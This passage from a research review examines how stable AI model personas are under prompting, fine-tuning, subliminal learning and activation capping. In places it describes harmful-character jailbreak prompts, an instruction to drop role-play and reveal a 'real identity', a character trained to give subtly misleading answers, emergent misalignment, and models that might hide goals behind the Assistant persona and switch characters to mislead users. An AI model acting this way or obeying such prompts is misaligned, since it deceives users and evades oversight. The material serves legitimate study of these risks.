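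The recovery could also be superficial. In 18 sessions, the agent began to behave normally again after the user contradicted it. When asked who was speaking, it said it was Paul in only one of those sessions, compared with all 17 sessions in which the persona had stayed in place. *Stable Personas* found the opposite pattern, in which the self-description lasted and the behavior faded. The difference supports the idea that steady self-ratings depend largely on the model being able to read the description. However, the experiments cover only one model and one agent, and they test a missing prompt rather than a distant one.

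Leins and colleagues tested distance more directly by repeating the persona description during the conversation. This slowed the decline by 35 to 38%, while a two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22 to 27%. Each repetition was visible for only one reply. On average, ratings rose by 0.8 points in segments with a repeated description and fell by 5.2 points in segments without one, although the fall includes the early drop before any reminders.

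Keeping the description in view therefore helps, but doesn't seem to be enough. In the last segment, the model received the full description again just before one of its two replies, yet the average rating was still only 13.2, half its starting value. Repeating the description after five segments instead of three made little difference to the total decline.

Telling the model how to behave next worked best. A separate model compared the latest ratings with those from the first segment and wrote a short instruction to correct the differences. These instructions slowed the decline by 87%. This figure probably overstates the benefit, because the instructions targeted the same questionnaire items that measured success. But the result suggests that the models could still portray the character and mainly lacked a prompt to do so.

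The type of task can have the same effect. Characters in a story who want incompatible things keep having reasons to act on their values, whereas a chat about school can drift to topics such as lunch. Ordinary requests draw out the assistant most. Requests that pull a persona such as Lestat towards the assistant may also keep the default persona in place. This would fit *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which reports that the default persona drifts only slightly in conversations about coding and writing and most in those about therapy and philosophy.

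Very long coding sessions may be an exception. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that the default persona drifted during such sessions in models from ten organizations. The amount of drift varied widely, even among models from the same developer, and whether a model reasoned before answering didn't predict how much it drifted.

Newer models can't be the main reason for ANIMASK's steady scores. Leins and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and their average rating fell by nearly three quarters without reminders. Model generation may explain more of the difference between ANIMASK and the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who found drift even in answers to direct questions. They used older, mostly small models and far longer dialogues than ANIMASK's stories, which lasted a median of 18 rounds.

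Language models judged the answers in all of these studies, but with different instructions. ANIMASK's judge saw the persona card and took off points for answers that violated it. The observers in the ADHD studies didn't see the persona and gave points for symptoms they noticed. If a character becomes bland, the observers will notice fewer symptoms, but a bland answer may not violate anything on the card.

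The ANIMASK scores support this. When GPT-5.5 played the same stories without any cards, its interview answers still averaged about 79 out of 100, because the model could infer much about the characters from the story. With the cards, they averaged 91 to 96. The cards also limited the decline in the trait score, which fell by 13 points over the story without them but ended within 5 points of its starting value with them.

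## Traits produced by training or steadied inside the network

Training changes a model's weights, while prompting adds text to its input, so a trained trait might last longer than a prompted one. If so, the trait should appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it, carry over to tasks unlike the training data, and remain when a user tries to make the model drop it.

*The Personality Illusion* found that instruction tuning made models' self-reports more stable, but instruction tuning changes many things about a model at once. Several newer experiments used narrower training, which makes it easier to see where a trait comes from. Others did not change the weights and looked for the model's character in its internal activity, where researchers can also try to keep it stable.

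### Reading texts from one field

The least direct method is to continue a model's pre-training on texts from a particular field. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) did this with the base model Llama 3 8B. They made 11 versions, including a "legal analyst" trained on US court documents and a "literary classicist" trained on old books. Each corpus supplied about 69 million tokens. They then gave every version a 1,000-item Big Five test and concluded that the training had produced stable personality profiles.

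The scores don't support this. Across the original model and its 11 versions, every trait average was between 2.75 and 3.46 on a five-point scale, and the answers behind each average had a standard deviation of 1.07 to 1.58. A model that picked ratings at random would average 3 with a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41, close to the results for most versions.

Some of the differences may still be real. If each trait had about 200 items, chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest of 12 models about 0.3 points apart. The actual gaps ranged from 0.28 for agreeableness to 0.53 for conscientiousness. Training on text may therefore have shifted a few traits slightly without any persona prompt, but Wang and colleagues didn't retest the models or try to persuade them to change their answers.

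They looked for effects on other tasks by correlating trait scores with results on knowledge exams. Extraversion had a correlation of 0.43 with results on the harder exam's science questions, below the roughly 0.58 needed to distinguish a correlation from zero with 12 models. The original model had the highest extraversion score and the best results in six of that exam's seven subject groups, so this one model may account for much of the link.

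Wang and colleagues attribute the traits to the style of the training texts. In their introduction, they name frequent commands as a cause of extraversion. Yet the version trained partly on mathematics, whose training texts contained the most commands, scored 2.99 for extraversion, below the original model's 3.33. With 11 versions, five measures of style and five traits, it is easy to find an explanation for any single score.

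### Steadier answers with the wrong profile

*Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* describes models trained on 2,467 essays by people whom a dataset classifies as high or low on each Big Five trait, which gives 32 possible profiles. Training made the models' questionnaire answers less variable, but no version reproduced more than three of the profiles. Guessing would get one right on average, and Gemma 7B reproduced three before this training.

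The models failed even though the questionnaire prompt named the traits they were supposed to show. One version asked for answers from someone "positive in openness, positive in conscientiousness" and so on. Even if the profiles had matched, then, the experiment couldn't have shown that a trait appeared without a prompt.

An exact match on five traits is a harsh standard, because modest success on single traits could look like failure on the full profile. A model that got each trait right 62% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 0.62⁵ ≈ 9% of the time, or about three times in 32. Still, the trained models didn't clearly do better than the untrained ones by this standard.

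The reduced variation, which the paper reports across all 32 personality types, may be part of the failure. If the researchers pooled the answers from all the assigned profiles, a model that responded less to its profile would give more uniform answers and so look more stable.

### Training on choices

A more direct approach is to train the behavior itself. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) investigated whether a model that learns to make choices like a depressed person will also describe itself the way a depressed person would.

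The researchers had a language model write 1,000 everyday scenarios for depression and 1,000 for paranoia, based on psychiatric diagnostic criteria. Each scenario came with two healthy responses and two unhealthy ones. In one example, a neighbor looks at your house, and the paranoid response is to conclude that the neighbor is monitoring you and close the blinds. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B to pick an unhealthy response by giving only its number. They trained other versions to pick healthy responses, random ones, or negative ones that weren't specific to either diagnosis.

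They then measured how much probability each version gave to the symptomatic answers on clinical questionnaires. These are the averages for Qwen:

| Responses chosen in training | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressive | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Generally negative | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The generally negative version scored high on both questionnaires, whereas the depressive version scored high mainly on the depression questionnaire and the paranoid version mainly on the paranoia one. This makes it unlikely that the training merely taught the models to prefer gloomy answers or damaged them in some general way.

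The questionnaires resemble the training, however, since both involve choosing from a list and cover the symptoms of the same disorders. Sentence completion resembles it less. Given the words "I feel", the healthy version of Llama continued with "grateful" 40% of the time. The depressive version's most likely continuations were "tired" (8%), "sad" (5%) and "nothing" (4%). Nothing in the prompt suggested depression, and during training the model had only output a digit.

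To see how selective the change was, Milano and Marocco compared next-word predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*),

which is 0 when two sets of probabilities, *P* and *Q*, are identical and grows as they move apart. Between the healthy and depressive versions of Qwen, it averaged 1.10 for psychological sentences and 0.35 for unrelated ones, such as "The capital of France is". For Llama the figures were 0.88 and 0.50, so the training had also changed predictions that have nothing to do with mood.

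In the experiments with persona prompts, self-descriptions changed much more than behavior. In this experiment, training only on choices changed self-descriptions too. This is good evidence that narrow training can produce a trait that appears without a prompt and in at least one new kind of task, though that task covered only ten sentence openings and one word of output.

There is less evidence on persistence. When told to act paranoid, the original Qwen added reminders that it was an AI and urged the user to seek help. When asked whether people were trying to harm it, the version trained to be paranoid complained about a silent boss and friends who spread rumors, with no disclaimers. But this is a single example, and the question is practically a leading one. Milano and Marocco didn't ask the trained models to stop being paranoid, and they leave long-term stability an open question.

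### Character training

AI companies use *character training* to shape the assistant persona during post-training, but they don't publish the full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built a public version and applied it to tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a malicious one that hides bad intentions behind helpful advice. The method works like this:

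1. The researchers write a *constitution*, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous character's list includes being comfortable joking about its own imperfections.
2. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers many prompts with the constitution in view, and the student model answers the same prompts without it. The researchers then train the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.
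3. The student writes 10,000 texts about itself and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers train it once more on all of these.

The self-written texts add details that the constitution lacks. In one, the nonchalant version of Llama writes that its name is short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

After training, the models are given no prompt describing the character. To measure what had changed, Maiya and colleagues offered each model two traits at a time from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. A judge model then inferred the chosen trait from the reply. The researchers used 25,000 of these choices to rate each trait, much as chess players are rated from their wins and losses.

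Training for the loving character raised the average correlation between the three models' trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. The models also became less likely to choose opposing traits, such as arrogance, although the constitutions describe only what the character should be like.

Two features of the design may exaggerate this convergence. All three models learned from the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, so they may have learned its particular version of a loving assistant. GLM 4.5 Air was also the judge, and it may recognize its own style more easily than another model would. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based judgments may be circular and recommend checking them with human raters.

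Whether the characters carry over to new kinds of task is less certain. The test requests were new, but most called for an ordinary chat reply. The researchers also describe the training as changing the manner of replies more than their content. When a user asked where to buy steroids, for example, five of Llama's characters declined to help, each in a different tone.

The malicious character is the best sign of a wider effect. Llama's score on a multiple-choice knowledge exam fell from 67% to 54% with this character, but only to 65% with the loving one, which had the same amount of training. The malicious constitution calls for subtly misleading information, so the model may have answered wrongly in character. However, the training data already contained subtly wrong answers to factual questions, so the exam was not an entirely new kind of task.

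To test the characters under pressure, Maiya and colleagues added eight instructions to 500 requests, including one to ignore any role-play and answer in a way true to the model's "real identity". They then used a separate classifier to identify which of the 11 characters had written each reply. Models assigned a character by a system prompt often reverted to the generic assistant, while the trained characters were the easiest to recognize on average.

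Telling a model to stop role-playing is partly a test of its default behavior. A model prompted to be sarcastic follows the instruction by dropping the role, while a model trained to be sarcastic can follow it and remain sarcastic, because that is now how it normally responds. The result shows that training changed the default, which a lasting trait requires, but an instruction to be earnest and formal would be a harder test of whether the sarcasm survives.

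In another test, the original model wrote the first reply, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. The generic first reply might pull the model back towards the ordinary assistant. These are the classifier's scores, where 1 means that it identified every character correctly:

| Model | Trained on the teacher's answers only | With the self-written texts as well |
|---|---|---|
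| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The self-written texts helped every model considerably. The extra training might have helped whatever its content, and the researchers propose varying the amount and source of these texts to find out. The conversation was also only two turns long, whereas the declines in prompted personas built up over dozens of turns.

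Maiya and colleagues report that only the malicious character noticeably reduced general ability, but in their results Qwen's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 54.7% to about 48% with both the loving character and one devoted to human flourishing. That drop is several times larger than the margin of error.

### Traits passed on through numbers

In step 2 of character training, which is a form of distillation, the trait is plainly visible in the teacher's answers. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass through outputs that seem unrelated to it, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give the teacher a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards any output that contains anything else.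 The student trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists without seeing the system prompt. When later asked for its favorite animal, it may answer "cat" far more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues saw this effect when teacher and student came from the same pre-trained model, a condition that Maiya and colleagues cite as a reason for training their models on self-written texts. The shared origin probably matters because a love of cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to produce, in a way that depends on its weights. A student that starts with the same weights can learn to produce those numbers through some of the same weight changes, which also affect its answers about animals. In an unrelated model, producing those numbers wouldn't be connected to a love of cats in the same way.

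These experiments are a form of distillation, because one model learns from another's outputs, but they aren't evidence that shrinking a model creates traits. The student is the same size as the teacher, and the trait comes from the teacher's prompt. When developers distill a large model into a small one, the two usually start from different weights, so a trait shouldn't transfer through outputs that don't display it. A small student can still pick up a trait from replies that do display it, as Maiya and colleagues' student models did.

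Nief and colleagues also found that the effect is fragile. They trained their students with LoRA, a cheap method that freezes the original weights *W*₀ and learns a small correction to them:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*.

*B* and *A* are narrow matrices, *α* scales the correction, and the rank *r* limits how complicated the correction can be. For a layer with 4,000 × 4,000 = 16 million weights, a correction of rank 8 has only 64,000 numbers. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles transferred best at rank 64. Both transferred less well at lower and higher ranks, and neither transferred when the researchers trained all the weights.

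The system prompt mattered just as much. Before training, 8.9% of Qwen's replies mentioned wolves. The percentages below show how often its replies mentioned them after training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves.

| System prompt during training | Tested with Qwen's usual prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's usual prompt | **50.4** | 12.9 | 19.9 |
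| None | 2.3 | **16.0** | 18.8 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7 | 13.0 | **95.7** |

In each column, only the version trained with the matching prompt stands out, and the difference is small with no prompt. When the researchers switched on the learned correction only where the model was processing the word "Qwen" in its system prompt, most of the preference for cats or eagles returned. The preference largely vanished when they switched the correction on everywhere else instead.

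A preference that depends on one word in the system prompt is closer to a conditioned response than to a personality-like trait. This dependence may not apply to all subliminal learning, since Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI fine-tunes by an undisclosed method. Still, it is a reason to test any trained trait with a different system prompt. Milano and Marocco also used LoRA, as did Maiya and colleagues, although their training data displayed the traits openly.

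### Finding the default character inside a model

Some researchers have tried to steady the character a model already has. They first need to detect that character in the model's *activations*, the numbers each layer of the network computes while processing text. *The Assistant Axis* describes how this worked in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers first wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They had the model answer the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role, and another model filtered out answers that didn't fit the role. They then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector, or list of numbers, for each role. They did the same for the model's default character.

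They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the role vectors vary most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to professional ones such as reviewers and consultants. The default character lay close to the professional end.

The *Assistant Axis* itself comes from a simpler calculation, which subtracts the average role vector from the default one. Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (5, 2) for the default character and (1, 2) for the roles. The difference is (4, 0), so the axis points along the first activation, and a reply with activations (2, 3) has position 2 on it.

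The researchers tested whether the axis affects behavior by shifting the models' activations along it while the models wrote. When they shifted Qwen's activations away from the assistant end, it stopped introducing itself as a language model and, when playing an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Shifting activations towards the assistant end made the models less likely to comply when a prompt assigned them a harmful character.

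### Drift along the axis

The researchers also tracked the models' positions through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. In conversations about therapy and philosophy, the drift tended to come after the user showed emotional vulnerability or pressed the model about its own nature.

The content of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. This suggests that the model responds to each message largely afresh. It seems to move further from its default character because the messages become more intimate or strange, not simply because time passes. In one conversation, Qwen began in the role of a broker of illegal trading tips, but moved back towards the assistant end after a series of ordinary how-to questions. It then refused the next harmful request about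 half the time.

Distance from the assistant end also correlated with harmful replies (0.39 to 0.52), but the two are distinct. The demon role gave many more harmful answers than the angel role, though both were about equally far from the default.

### Capping the activations

The researchers' remedy, *activation capping*, acts only when a model's position falls below a threshold *τ*. It changes the activations *h* to

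*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0),

where *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position along it. With a threshold of 4, the reply with activations (2, 3) would become (4, 3). A reply at position 5 would stay as it was. In practice, the researchers capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

They tested this with 1,100 prompts that assign a character likely to agree to harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts worked 65 to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. Roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts would still work.

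Capping may reduce performance more than this suggests. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and chose the best using the same tests, so it may do less well on new tests. Some stronger settings did reduce performance. Capping also requires access to a model's internal activity while it runs, and the researchers didn't try it on reasoning models or on the most capable models of the time.

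Capping visibly helped in replays of simulated conversations. Uncapped, Qwen assured a user with growing delusions that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", but it answered the same messages more cautiously when capped. However, the replays are selected cases, and capping controls only how close a model stays to its assistant character. The researchers didn't measure whether capping would make the model's extraversion or caution more stable from one question to the next.

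There are also directions for individual traits, such as sycophancy, a tendency to hallucinate and "evil", which Chen, Arditi and colleagues extracted in *Persona Vectors* (2025). As Marks and colleagues describe the work, strengthening a direction produces the behavior, and both prompts and training can move a model along it. The "evil" direction breaks down into components, such as those for insults and conspiracy theories, that are also active when a model reads ordinary pre-training text. Developers could therefore use such directions to notice when new training data is changing a model's character.

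### Selecting a character from many

If training and prompts move a model along the same directions, training may mostly choose among characters the model can already play. (Ye and colleagues' pruned subnetworks suggested something similar.) This idea underlies the *persona selection model* of Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, in which post-training selects one of the many characters learned in pre-training, the Assistant, and refines it.

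On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. The relevant question is what sort of character would give this answer to this request. The strictest version treats the process as an application of Bayes' rule:

*P*(character | answer) ∝ *P*(character) × *P*(answer | character, request).

Suppose a model initially assigns a 95% probability to the Assistant being an honest helper and 5% to it being a saboteur. The helper would write insecure code unasked 1% of the time, and the saboteur 60% of the time. After one example of such code, the probability of the saboteur rises to 0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 76%. If the user had requested insecure code for a class, both characters would have written it, so the probabilities would have stayed the same.

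Real models behave somewhat like this. Training a model on insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. This doesn't happen when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, a model that learned to use archaic names for birds also began to claim that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

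Evidence also comes from activity inside the models. In GPT-4o, a pattern of activity that largely controls emergent misalignment is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. *The Assistant Axis* found nearly identical main directions in the base and tuned versions of Gemma. Some of this similarity may come from the text, because the base model was processing the tuned model's answers. But pushing base models towards the assistant end of the axis made them more likely to complete "My job is to" with supportive professional work, which suggests that the direction has a similar meaning before post-training.

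The theory fits several of the training results. A character who keeps declining invitations is probably tired and sad, so a model that learns to make such choices should describe itself that way. It also makes sense that the loving character rejected arrogance without being told to, because loving people are rarely arrogant, in life or in fiction. Court documents, by contrast, contain little evidence about how an assistant behaves.

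Subliminal learning is harder to explain as the model choosing a character. A list of three-digit numbers does little to suggest a character who loves cats, and any explanation has to include the weights that the teacher and student share. So at least some learned preferences seem to arise without anything that looks like choosing a character.

Marks and colleagues discuss other cases that are awkward for the theory. A model may give contradictory answers about whether 3 + 5 = 8 in a way that no plausible character would, or comply with a harmful request because it contains a string of gibberish. They argue that the model is portraying the Assistant badly, like an author who doesn't know a fact that a character should know. This may be right, but if human-like behavior supports the theory and strange behavior is treated as a failed portrayal, few observations could count against the theory.

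They also describe rival views about how much the Assistant's character explains. On one extreme view, the model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as a mask. On the other, the model is like a neutral simulator, and all goals belong to the characters it simulates. An intermediate view is that a simple mechanism might switch between characters to serve an aim that none of them has. For example, a model might answer most questions as a well-informed character but switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020 when asked about the 2024 Olympics. This would mislead the user even though neither character was lying, so it couldn't be predicted from either character's honesty.

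One experiment counts against treating a tuned model as a pure simulator, because the Assistant's preferences affected text that wasn't in the Assistant's voice. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a user's message in which a coin toss would decide whether the task was a harmless probability problem or a program for poisoning a city's water. They had the model continue the user's text through the result of the toss. The coin landed on the side that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. The base version gave both sides about equal probability in most variants of the test.

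Several of the rival views are consistent with this. The model itself may have acquired the preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into the other characters the model writes. Marks and colleagues think much longer post-training could plausibly give models goals that don't belong to any character, but they saw no clear sign of this in 2025, when developers substantially increased post-training.
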